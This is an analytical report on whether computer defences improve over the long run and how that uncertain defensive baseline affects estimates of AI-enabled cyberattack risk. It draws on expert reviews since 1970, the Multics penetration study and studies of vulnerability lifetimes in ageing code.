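# Whether computer security improves over the long run, and how far risk assessments can rely on it

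## What a level of security is and why risk assessments need one

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and the data on them under their owners' control. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) dates the field's founding document, the Ware Report, to 1970. Specialists still disagree about whether defenders have improved relative to attackers since then, which matters to anyone who has to estimate harm some years ahead.

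Suppose an assessor in 2026 must judge how much damage people could do in 2030 by using a certain AI system to break into computers. She can test which flaws the system finds and which attacks it completes. But the damage depends just as much on the hospitals, banks and power companies that would be attacked, which the tests leave out. If by 2030 most hospitals install security fixes within a day and keep spare copies of their records offline, an AI system that writes attack programs for flaws made public a month earlier would mostly be a nuisance. If they still run today's machines, attacks using the same system could force them to close wards. So she needs an estimate, or at least a range, for how well these organizations will defend themselves in 2030.

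### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats finding the flaw and writing the exploit as separate jobs that call for different skills. A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about and so have no fix for. Once disclosed, it becomes a known vulnerability. The vendor usually issues a fix, called a patch, but attackers can still use the flaw on any machine that does not have the patch installed. Patching time is the time from a patch's release to its installation on the systems that need it.

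One well-known case involves all of these. The US National Security Agency kept a set of powerful exploits secret for at least five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them, and within two months attackers had used them in two worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. A fix existed by the time WannaCry spread, and the worm worked only on older versions of Windows whose users had not installed it. The public damage therefore occurred during users' patching time, through a vulnerability that was known by then but had been a zero-day while the agency kept it secret.

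The defensive baseline is the level of protection that targets of a given kind actually have at a given date, rather than what the best products could provide or what regulations require. A baseline therefore has to specify both the kind of target and the date, as in "the baseline of regional hospitals in 2030". The AI risk literature also uses "baseline" for an amount of risk, whereas the defensive baseline is one of the things that determine the risk. Halstead and Righetti use the word for the damage to expect if AI stops improving. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the risk when attackers get no real help from AI.

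A defensive baseline describes a class of targets, which places it between the narrowest and widest of the five levels at which, according to Healey, people compare attack with defence. The narrowest level is a single machine facing a threat, and the widest is all attackers and defenders everywhere. His example is the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a software component present on hundreds of millions of devices. Fixing one server belongs to the narrowest level, and the worldwide push to fix tens of millions of them belongs to the widest.

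### Absolute and relative security

Absolute security is how hard a system is to break by a fixed standard, while relative security is how hard it is for the attackers of its own time to break. A system's absolute security can improve while its relative security declines, and intrusion detection is a good example.

An intruder who gets into one computer in an organisation usually needs time to spread to the computers that matter, and defenders want to detect the intruder before that happens. According to Healey, victims in 2016 took months or longer to detect nearly 70 per cent of breaches and detected about 25 per cent within days. By 2020 these shares had reversed. Meanwhile, criminal groups had become substantially faster at moving on from the first computer.

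In 2016, the staff of a hypothetical hospital take 20 days to notice an intruder. Intruders that year need 30 days to reach the patient records, so the staff stop them. By 2020 the staff notice an intruder after 5 days, but intruders need only 2 days to reach the records. The hospital now notices intruders four times as fast and would stop those of 2016 even sooner, but it loses the records to those of 2020.

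Better defence may not explain all of the real gain in detection. Healey suspected in 2021 that much of the gain came from ransomware, because criminals who lock a victim's files for ransom have to reveal the attack to demand payment. But Healey (2024) reported in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* that the improvement holds even after controlling for ransomware.

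The distinction limits what an assessor can infer from past data. The number of breaches in a period depends on both the attackers and the defenders of that period, so breach counts track relative security at best. The estimate for 2030 involves an attacker with a stronger AI system than past attackers had. To predict how well he would do, the assessor needs to know how hard the targets are to breach by some fixed standard, and then compare that with his abilities. If she extrapolates the old breach rate instead, she assumes that the balance between attackers and defenders will stay the same.

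### Why the baseline is a distribution

When WannaCry struck, an average level of security for Windows would not have accurately described either Windows 10 or the older versions. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that 400 million computers in active use ran Windows 8 or an older version, out of perhaps two billion computers in the world. About a fifth of all computers were therefore open to the worm unless their users had installed the fix. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had compromised.

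Patching times vary in the same way. In data from 2008 to 2014 that Halstead and Righetti cite, a fix took between 15 and 268 days to reach half of users, depending on the software, and between 129 and 799 days to reach 90 per cent. Owners of Microsoft Exchange mail servers moved much faster in 2021, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in them. They had fixed 80 per cent of the servers after 10 days and a little over 92 per cent after 23 days, which still left up to one server in thirteen vulnerable.

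Organisations differ at least as much as machines do. Healey thought that a well-resourced few, the "security one-percent", might find and fix every copy of Log4j they owned, but that the hundreds or thousands of customers and suppliers they depend on would not. In this report, "leading organisations" are those like the first group, with ample security staff and money, and "trailing organisations" are those like the second, with little of either. Records of losses also show this split.

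Which part of the distribution matters depends on the attack, so the mean alone is not enough. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability 0.01 against nine hospitals in ten and with probability 0.5 against the tenth. An attacker who chooses a hospital at random succeeds with the mean probability, 0.059. A criminal who first scans for the weakest hospital succeeds with probability 0.5, however much the other nine spend on security. A spy who wants one patient's file from a particular well-run hospital succeeds with probability 0.01.

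Murray, Quarks and colleagues made some allowance for this by modelling ransomware against small and large firms separately. In their models, as AI systems improve, successful attacks per attacker rise steeply for attackers who target small firms and only modestly for those who target large ones. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For the baseline, the useful part is the gap between the two results, which a single model of all firms would not have shown.

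### The structure of the estimate

For a given year *T*, the estimate has this form:

R(T) = A(T) × P(success | C(T), B(T)) × L(T)

R is the risk, in expected loss per year. A is the chance that someone attempts the attack that year, or the expected number of attempts where there are many. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the attackers' capability C and the defensive baseline B at that date. L is the loss from a success. Safety engineers have long used formulas of this form. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also defines risk as frequency times probability times harm, and divides the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes.

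Because B is a distribution, P is really a weighted sum:

P = w₁ × P(success | C, b₁) + w₂ × P(success | C, b₂) + …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are levels of protection, and each weight w is the share of attempts made on targets at that level. For the criminal who scans for weak hospitals, nearly all the weight is on the lowest levels.

For a target at one level, Murray, Barrett and colleagues break P down into the steps of an attack, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and spreading. If the attacker must succeed at every step, P is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Small changes in the baseline can therefore have a large effect on the expected loss. Suppose attackers with the 2030 system make 200 attempts a year on regional hospitals, each attempt has five steps, and each success costs $5 million (all invented figures). With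 a chance of 0.8 at each step, P is 0.33 and the expected loss is about $328 million a year. With the same AI system, the loss falls to $78 million if better defences cut the chance at each step to 0.6, and rises to $590 million if defences decay and the chance rises to 0.9.

This arithmetic probably exaggerates, because an attacker who fails at a step can often try another way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues list the all-or-nothing treatment of steps among the limitations of their models. However, B enters the formula in only one place, although it affects risk in at least three ways. Weak defences also attract more attempts, a link that Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge but leave out for computational reasons. Defences affect the size of the loss too. NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk, and one backup server in Ghana survived only because a power cut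 had taken it offline.

Halstead and Righetti use a shorter formula, which multiplies the capability of a class of attackers by their willingness and the damages. Defence has no separate term, but it affects capability and damages, because an attacker counts as capable only if his worm gets past the defences of the time, and the damages depend on how far the worm spreads. They work out what AI would add "assuming no benefits to defense".

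The marginal risk from a new AI system is the risk with the system minus the risk from what attackers could already do. An error in B does not cancel in this subtraction, because the difference itself depends on B. A better tool adds little to attackers' success rate where defences are so poor that attackers succeed without it, or so good that they fail even with it. It adds the most for targets that hold today but would not hold against the new system, and nobody can say how many of those there are without knowing B.

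### Three assumptions about the future baseline

The assessor can assume that the baseline stays the same until 2030, improves, or worsens. Assuming no change is as strong a claim as the other two, even though it can look like no assumption at all. It is also ambiguous. It could mean that absolute security stays the same, in which case hospitals face the attackers of 2030 with the defences of 2026, and nobody has responded to AI in the meantime. Or it could mean that relative security stays the same, which would be unlikely because defenders would have to match every gain attackers make and no more.

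Murray, Quarks and colleagues took the first reading. They left out new defences because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their companion paper on method looks only twelve months ahead, and a fixed baseline is a tolerable approximation over that period. It is much less tolerable over four years, because Microsoft releases a major new version of its operating system about every three years, as Halstead and Righetti note.

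Assuming that security will improve means taking credit for a safeguard, that is, lowering an estimate of risk because a safeguard is assumed to work. The assumption has some basis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, points out that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice later. But assessors can easily confuse what ought to happen with what will happen. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for the baseline level of security across society to rise, which is a statement of need and gives no probability. If security does not improve, an assessor who assumed it would has approved a system based on protection that does not exist.

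Assuming decline as a precaution can do harm, because an assessor may hold back a system that defenders would have used to find and repair their own flaws. The assumption does have some support. Equipment outlives its vendor's support, and Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that a more capable AI system would raise the risk from worms for somewhere between two weeks and three months after its release, because AI speeds up the writing of exploits and fixes more than the installation of fixes. They call the longer-term effect ambiguous. The baseline is a question of fact, though a hard one, and whether to risk being too pessimistic or too optimistic about it is a matter for decision rules.

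### What each kind of evidence measures

Nobody observes B directly. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they noticed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that figures for the success of each step, broken down by type of attacker and defender, are rare.

In 2024, Healey proposed tracking many indicators over time in three groups: threat (how hard attackers have to work), vulnerability (how sound the software is and how well its users maintain it) and impact (how much harm follows). He cares more about the direction and rough size of a trend than about exact values. That may be enough to judge a policy, but the assessor's formula also needs a level. One of his examples does give a level, a possible goal of cutting the average time to detect an intruder from 7–10 days in 2024 to under 24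 hours by 2030, but a goal is not a forecast. Studies of the attack–defence balance, the relative return to attackers and defenders from the same additional effort, also don't provide a level. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments about which way AI may push that balance from its current state, but doesn't conclude which side will come out ahead.

The evidence therefore comes in pieces, each of which measures something slightly different:

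- Expert assessments record how specialists of a given date judged the contest between attackers and defenders. They reach back furthest, and they mostly concern relative security.
- Studies of code count the flaws that people find in a program as it ages. This comes close to absolute security, for one product at a time, but the count also depends on how hard people look.
- Before-and-after comparisons isolate the effect of a single change in practice, such as a move to programming languages with memory safety, which rule out a large class of flaws in how programs read and write memory.
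- Incident records show outcomes: breaches, losses, and how long defenders took to respond. Attempts, capability and baseline are all mixed together in them.
- The cost of attack, taken from exploit prices or from trial break-ins, measures what an attacker must spend to succeed, though prices also move with demand.
- Models of the contest between attackers and defenders, which the results of AI-assisted bug-finding in 2026 can now test, bear on how the baseline may shift from here.

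## Expert assessments of computer security from 1970 to 2025

Since 1970 the US government has repeatedly asked panels of specialists what is wrong with computer security. Because the panels judged the same field at different dates, an assessor can compare their reports to see which complaints recur. Some of the same people worked on the early reports, so those reports are not independent opinions. James Anderson and Edward Glaser sat on both the 1970 task force and the 1972 panel. Roger Schell managed the 1972 study for the Air Force, helped break into a well-protected system for the 1974 evaluation, and argued in 2002 that security had got worse since 1974.

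### The military reviews of 1970 to 1974

The first reviews responded to time-sharing, which let many people at separate terminals run programs on one computer at once. A locked room could protect a computer used by only one cleared group, but not a shared one. In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation to find ways of protecting classified files on shared machines. The task force produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), known as the Ware Report.

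The task force distinguished closed environments, where cleared users work at guarded terminals over protected lines, from open ones, where some users have no clearance and nobody guards the terminals or the lines. By this definition, any hospital that connects its records to the internet runs an open system. The technology of 1970 could protect a closed system acceptably, but not an open one. The task force expected substantial improvement if research went well, since designers were "still on the steep part of the learning curve".

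Two years later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a research plan that a panel had drawn up for the Air Force. The panel worried most about the malicious user, who has an account on the system and writes programs to take it over. Designers had built controls against accidents without planning for such a user, and the panel saw little chance of adding real security afterwards. The panel also thought the Ware Report might have done harm, because the report's criteria for secure systems were necessary but not sufficient.

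The panel's most striking evidence came from "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems with permission. No known team had ever failed. But the panel put little weight on these tests, because a break-in reveals only one flaw, and a failed attempt doesn't show that a system has none. The record also can't be used to measure a trend, because it counts a break-in the same way whether it took an afternoon or a year.

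The next review, of Multics, did record the effort. Multics was a time-sharing system designed for security from the start, and in the early 1970s it was probably the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force wanted it improved, but its manufacturer, Honeywell, replied that it was already secure enough, so Schell and a fellow officer, Paul Karger, set out to break in. They published the results in 1974 and reprinted them with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell 2002).

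They aimed to find only one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They guessed at a weak point, confirmed it, debugged the attack on an Air Force copy of Multics, and then used it against the system at MIT. A test program that ran on the hardware for 1,100 hours found no failing security component, but it revealed a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its permission check. They also found three flaws in the software. With these they could overwrite the system's record of who they were and act as any user, including the security officer, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They could also reset the dates that maintenance staff used to check for tampering.

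The break-ins took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. According to Karger and Schell, a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same. On the newer Honeywell machine that replaced the one at MIT, they exploited one flaw less than five hours after finding it.

The evaluators also planted a harmless change in the Multics software at MIT that could have been turned into a back door by altering one instruction. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the change to customers, including the Pentagon. The published evaluation hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, during a security audit at General Motors.

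Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure, but was significantly better than its competitors. They judged that, with improvements, the Air Force could use it where every user had at least a Secret clearance. Opening it to other users would require rebuilding it around a security kernel, a core small enough for its designers to prove correct.

Work on that kernel began, but in August 1976 Air Force command ordered an end to all the service's computer security work. Karger and Schell describe the project as successful and cheap, and Anderson's panel had estimated that its research plan could save perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers. Even a good research programme may be cancelled before it improves defences, which limits how far a risk assessment can rely on one.

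### The claim that security had got worse

In their 2002 commentary, Karger and Schell wrote that security "has gotten worse, not better". They started with what Multics had that later systems lacked.

The clearest case is the buffer overflow, which by 2002 was among the most common ways of breaking into computers. A program writes more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to make the computer run his own instructions. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published record of Multics. Its developers wrote it in PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the program cuts or pads text to fit. In C, the language of Unix and much later software, programmers have to check lengths themselves. The Multics hardware also helped, because it blocked anything stored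 as data from being run.

Multics was also small. Its core took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. SELinux, a set of security controls that the National Security Agency wrote for Linux, took up about 1,767 kilobytes in 2002, not counting Linux itself. Every Multics customer also received the later security improvements as part of the standard product, so developers had to make their applications work with the controls. Other manufacturers sold such improvements as options, and many application developers did not know they existed.

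Experts in the 1970s judged even the improved Multics fit only for closed use. Karger and Schell argue that the systems of 2002 were weaker than Multics, yet their owners connected them to the internet. Karger and Schell give four possible explanations: the new systems are more secure than they seem, attackers are less capable or motivated, the information is worth less, or people will not face the need for better technology. They clearly believe the last. They leave out the possibility that owners know their systems are weak and connect them anyway, because being connected is worth more to them than the losses they expect.

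This is a serious argument against steady progress, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- Karger and Schell did not attack a 2002 system. They compared features, and give no figure for Windows or Linux to set beside the 257 hours.
- Few people used Multics, and they were an unusual group. The sites that Karger and Schell mention belonged to MIT, the Air Force, Honeywell and General Motors. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon bought five large systems, and other customers were agencies "concerned with secure operation", according to Multicians, a website on the system's history. A short list of published flaws may partly mean that few people were looking.
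- Multics never met the standard by which they judge its successors. Course slides from UC Riverside put its core at about 54,000 lines of code, too many to verify formally.
- One of the security kernels they cite as proof that better technology existed, GEMSOS, was partly Schell's own design.
- Their comparison dates from 2002, the year Microsoft began to change how it wrote software, so it says nothing about the effect of that change.

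Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, gives a different account of why Multics disappeared. He argues that when Honeywell put it on sale in 1973, it was an excellent solution to the problems of 1964, but by then it was too expensive, it depended on one maker's hardware, and customers were moving from one big shared computer to many small ones. The special hardware also proved unnecessary, since later research systems such as KeyKOS reached comparable security on ordinary microprocessors with simpler protections. So the best available design did not get worse between 1973 and 2002. But Shapiro agrees with Karger and Schell about the systems most people used. Neither Unix nor Windows kept or successfully replaced the foundations of Multics security, and by 2004 the world depended on a great deal of insecure software.

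The argument therefore holds only for the basic level of protection on ordinary machines. That level fell, or at least failed to rise, because computing moved to cheaper machines whose designers thought protection was unnecessary. Minicomputers had only a few users each and personal computers had one, so security seemed unimportant until networks connected them. If another class of cheap device spreads before 2030, the same thing could happen again, however secure older kinds of machines are by then.

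Karger and Schell were good at predicting kinds of attack but much less good at predicting how society would cope with them. In 1974 they described attackers hiding code in software updates, in the programs that start a computer, and in the compilers that turn source code into working programs. All of these attacks later appeared, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the compiler version after reading their report. In 2002 they called it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass without either disasters that destroyed much of the value of computers or products with effective security. With six years left, neither has clearly happened. Even NotPetya did not stop people from using computers.

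### Three lists of hard problems

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, examined computers in general use. It warned that the country had so far been lucky to escape a systematic attack, and called for common security principles that ordinary systems would meet. The InfoSec Research Council, a group of federal agencies that funded security research, published lists of "hard problems" in 1995 and 2005. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) presents a third list and summarizes the earlier two.

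The table matches the lists by subject, but only approximately, because the lists divide the field differently. Some of the verdicts on the 1995 problems may date from a retrospective that the council published in 2005.

| 1995 | 2005 | 2025 | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications security | No entry | No entry | Largely solved as research; mistakes in use continue |
| Denial of service | Availability of time-critical systems | No entry | No longer a significant threat to large providers; small ones remain exposed |
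| Information security for mobile warfare | No entry | No entry | Mostly a matter of implementation and standards |
| Controlled sharing of sensitive information | Global-scale identity management | No entry | Two-factor login is practical; control over widely shared data is still poor |
| Security of foreign and mobile code | No entry | Supply chain | Better ways to confine untrusted code; its origins are harder to check |
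| Application security | Building scalable secure systems | Secure development; secure composition | Some classes of flaw eliminated; no general method for whole systems |
| Intrusion detection; security management infrastructure | Situational understanding and attack attribution | Operational security | Unsolved |
| Intrusion response | Insider threat | Operational security | Most companies cannot practically recover from a catastrophic failure |
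| No entry | Enterprise-level security metrics | Risk assessment and trust | Few reliable measures |
| No entry | Information provenance | Information provenance, social media and disinformation | Same name, but the focus has moved from tracking data to fake media |
| No entry | Security with privacy | Human–system interactions, in part | Privacy choices still overwhelm users |
| No entry | No entry | Economic incentives; cyber-physical systems; artificial intelligence | New as separate entries |

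The problems nearest to a solution are those that a few specialists can solve for everyone. Cryptographers write a standard, software makers build it in, and millions of people get private connections without knowing how they work. Large internet companies can absorb floods of hostile traffic because they have sites in many places and technology for excluding attackers. But each organisation must do much of the work of detecting intruders and recovering from attacks itself, which trailing organisations can rarely manage. This is an inference from the lists, not something the 2025 committee says. If it is right, the assessor's hospitals will gain most where they can buy ready-made protection.

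The lists are good evidence that a problem has lasted. When three groups over thirty years all report that nobody can reliably detect intruders or build large secure systems, an assessor would need a strong reason to expect a solution by 2030. The lists are much weaker evidence of how fast security changes. "Building secure systems" would stay on a list whether an attack took ten times as long as before or half as long. An entry can also vanish because the next committee cared about something else. The earlier lists mostly covered research problems, whereas the 2025 committee also considered policy, incentives and the way people use systems, which explains some of its new entries.

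The lists are also biased towards bad news. The committees were asked to list unsolved problems, so they would have produced full lists even if security had improved greatly. Some officials also used the earlier lists to defend spending on the research named in them. The entries may still be correct, but the number of problems on a list is not evidence of how secure computers were.

### Why the 2025 committee still finds defence outpaced

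The 2025 committee did report progress from encryption, two-factor login, protection against hostile traffic, programming languages such as Rust, safer code libraries, and fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Developers widely adopt languages like Rust because they also speed up the work. Karger and Schell had praised PL/I, the language used for Multics, for preventing flaws of the same general kind, so the newer languages are bringing back an advantage of Multics after a long absence.

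Yet the committee concluded that, "despite significant progress", computer systems are outpacing the capacity to keep them safe. Most of its reasons concern how much more there is to secure. In 1978 the Unix operating system had about 10,000 lines of code, and a small team could know all of it. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines from many suppliers. A typical web application may contain hundreds of ready-made components, chosen from more than a million. People have also moved their banking and medical records online, and companies have connected pipelines and power stations to computer networks.

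Defenders' work can get harder even as code improves, as a calculation with invented flaw rates shows. Suppose the Unix of 1978 had one exploitable flaw per 1,000 lines, or 10 flaws in 10,000 lines. A modern system with 30 million lines and a flaw rate a hundred times lower would have 300, so defenders would have thirty times as many to find. The total does not measure risk, because how much the extra flaws help an attacker depends on which ones he can reach and how hard they are to exploit.

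Many attackers now have covert state support, and cryptocurrency gives criminals a fairly safe way to collect ransoms. Personal data from data brokers helps them write convincing messages to victims. A system with the same absolute security as in 2005 would therefore be less secure relative to the attackers it faces.

The committee also blames incentives. Suppliers seldom pay for the harm their insecure products cause, and buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Suppliers therefore earn little from spending more on security and have little reason to invest in better ways of measuring it. The National Academies call this a "measurement paradox". With few reliable measures of security, the committee could not calculate how fast capacity or the task was growing, so "outpacing" is its members' judgement of two trends that nobody has measured on a common scale.

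The committee writes that security practices for machines that sense or control physical things, such as medical devices and factory equipment, are often 10 or 15 years behind those of ordinary information technology. This is the closest it comes to giving a rate, and it does not say how it arrived at the figure. If the figure is right and the gap stays the same, many of the devices at a patient's bedside in 2030 will have the protection that office computers had between 2015 and 2020, the years around the WannaCry attack.

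## Studies of vulnerabilities in ageing code

The expert panels judged computer security as a whole. A narrower test is to follow one program for many years and see whether people start to run out of vulnerabilities to find. If the program contains a limited number and its developers fix each one reported, it should become safer with age. It won't if the fixes barely reduce the total, or if developers add new vulnerabilities as fast as they remove old ones.

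The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding and fixing flaws might not make software much safer. In three of the four operating systems he studied, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no convincing fall in the rate at which flaws were reported. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, pointed out that the public database he used could omit older versions of a program from the list of those affected, which made some flaws look younger than they were.

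### How researchers date a flaw

Ozment and Schechter used the program's own history instead. Developers usually keep a dated record of every change they make, so researchers can work out how old a flaw is:

1. They collect every vulnerability that people have reported in the program and merge duplicate reports.
2. They find the change that fixed each flaw, which shows which lines were at fault. The flaw's life ends on the date of the fix or of the first public report, whichever came earlier.
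3. They search earlier versions for the point at which the faulty code appeared. The flaw's life begins when the first release with that code comes out.
4. They group the flaws by starting date and count how many reports each group receives in each later period.

Grouping the flaws that were present on a given day matters because their number can only fall, whereas total reports can rise simply as the program grows.

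### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose it because, if vulnerability reports did not slow down there, they would presumably not slow down in systems whose developers cared less about security. The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998.

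Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87, or 62 per cent, were already present in the 1998 version. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had not changed since 1998, so old code contained flaws roughly in proportion to its size.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a bigger drop than chance would explain. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models that engineers use to estimate how many faults remain in a product. Only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 still in the code.

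The improvement was slow. Half of the old flaws found had lasted at least 2.6 years. The true figure is probably higher, because this one excludes flaws not yet found and counts only from 1998, even for flaws that were older.

New code had no fewer reported flaws per line than old code. In the first four years after release, people reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in the 1998 version. For the lines that developers added or changed in the next seven versions, the figures work out at 6.2 per million. The comparison is rough because the developers had audited the old code before the study began, which lowers its figure, and the method counts the contents of renamed files as new lines, which lowers the figure for new code.

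### The effect of search effort

People can report only the flaws they find, and how many they find depends on how hard they look. In a simple form:

reports per year = N × E × q

N is the number of flaws in the program, E is the number of people searching, and q is the share of the flaws that each person finds in a year. Researchers want to know N, but they see only the number of reports. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that their data do not include how many people searched, for how long, or with what skill.

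Suppose a program has 100 flaws and ten people search it. Each finds 2 per cent of the flaws in a year, and no two find the same flaw. They report 20 flaws, and the developers fix them all. The table shows four ways the second year might go.

| Second year | Flaws at the start | Searchers | Reports | Reports per searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 80 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Half the searchers lose interest | 80 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
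| Fifteen more searchers join | 80 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Half lose interest and a new release adds 20 flaws | 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |

If fifteen more searchers join, reports double even though the program has become safer. Reports halve if half the searchers leave and a new release adds 20 flaws, although the program is as unsafe as before. Reports per searcher would correctly show whether the program had become safer in every case, but nobody records the number of searchers.

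*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined up to a decade of data on popular operating systems and applications, and found that factors outside the software affected how fast people found flaws much more than the software itself did. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) describes an extreme case in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue. In 2014 one organisation analysing phone apps announced more than 800 vulnerabilities at once, enough to make a normally rare kind of flaw stand out in that year's figures.

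Search effort may also explain why studies of similar software disagree. *M-STAR* (2018) found that reports held steady or rose for one stable release of Debian, a version of Linux, and for two widely used packages. But many more people were looking for flaws by then than in 2006, so reports could have held steady even as the number of flaws shrank. The fall in OpenBSD reports could likewise mean that searchers had lost interest in old code. That seems somewhat less likely, because several organisations had begun to buy vulnerabilities by 2006, which gave people more reason to search.

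### Longer records and more programs

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. They used software to look up when developers had last changed each line that a fix altered, instead of reading old code by hand.

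In both products, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time, but in newly written code it went up and down with no clear improvement. Shi and colleagues concluded that both products had become safer, but their developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

Part of the fall comes from how the flaws were counted. A flaw in a 2019 release appears in the data only if somebody had found it by 2020, so recent releases look cleaner than they are. Shi and colleagues say this about the last few releases, but it is probably true of earlier ones too, because a tenth of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 4.2 years and the whole Firefox record covers only nine years. The early OpenBSD releases are better evidence, because people have had fifteen years or more to find the flaws in them.

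The median lifetime of the OpenBSD flaws in this study was 477 days, compared with at least 961 days for the old flaws in the 2006 study. This difference doesn't show that people now find flaws twice as fast, because Shi and colleagues used a dating method that makes flaws look younger than they are. When a fix altered several lines, they dated the flaw by the line that had changed most recently. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested a rule of this kind on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known and found that it underestimated their age by 347 days on average.

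Alexopoulos and colleagues took a weighted average of the dates of all the suspect lines instead. The estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel out, and the average for the test set was only 117 days too long. They applied the method to 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects and found that the average flaw lasted about four years before developers fixed it. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption.

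Search effort affects the lifetimes of discovered flaws less than it affects their number. If twice as many people pick flaws at random from the same program, they find twice as many flaws, but the average age of those flaws is the same.

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve:

share of flaws that last longer than *t* days = e^(−t/1501)

On this curve, a flaw that has survived for ten years is no more likely to be found next month than one introduced last week. About 38 per cent of flaws last more than four years. If the flaws present in 2026 follow the same curve, more than a third of those that people will eventually find will still be in the code in 2030. Users who don't install the fixes will remain exposed for longer. However, the curve is based on fixes made up to 2020, and people have since begun using AI systems to find flaws.

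The flaws that developers fixed also got older, by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were adding significantly fewer flaws. If they were, most of the flaws left to find would be old, but young flaws would also become scarce and the curve would change shape. Instead, the curve kept its shape and only stretched.

More encouragingly, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that in Chromium and some other projects, the average age of all the code rose faster than the average age of the flaws, which suggests that people have nearly stopped finding flaws in the oldest parts. They doubt that this is because nobody looks there any more, since searchers would then have to treat old and very old code very differently.

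Better tools produced no visible jump in security. Fuzzing, which tests software with odd inputs, became common in open-source projects around 2016, yet the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux followed the same trend as those of other flaws. Fuzzing tools found one batch of flaws in the Linux USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019. The data may understate fuzzing's benefit, since most of the bugs it finds in Linux never enter the public list of vulnerabilities.

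All these projects have active maintainers, but many others do not, and a program does not become more secure with age if nobody repairs it. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) traced 3,518 vulnerabilities in 1,411 libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. In 9.7 per cent of cases the latest release still had the flaw, and these unfixed flaws were on average more than eleven years old.

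### Whether new code has become safer

One way around the problem of search effort is to examine old and new code with the same tool. Static analysis tools scan source code for patterns that often lead to flaws, and they apply the same checks to every line. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, ran one such tool on every change to several thousand popular projects over five years. According to its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. The tool recognises only certain kinds of flaw and some of its warnings are false, but neither problem should make a real improvement in the kinds it does recognise look like a flat trend.

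In *An historical examination of open source releases and their vulnerabilities*, Edwards and Chen (2012) checked whether such warnings correspond to real flaws. They scanned successive releases of two mail programs, the Apache web server and OpenSSL, and compared the warnings with the rate at which people found exploitable flaws. When warnings rose or fell from one release to the next, the discovery rate tended to move the same way, with a moderate correlation. New releases were not always better than the ones they replaced. The discovery rate generally began to drop three to five years after a program's first release, though people looking for flaws might also move on to newer software around then.

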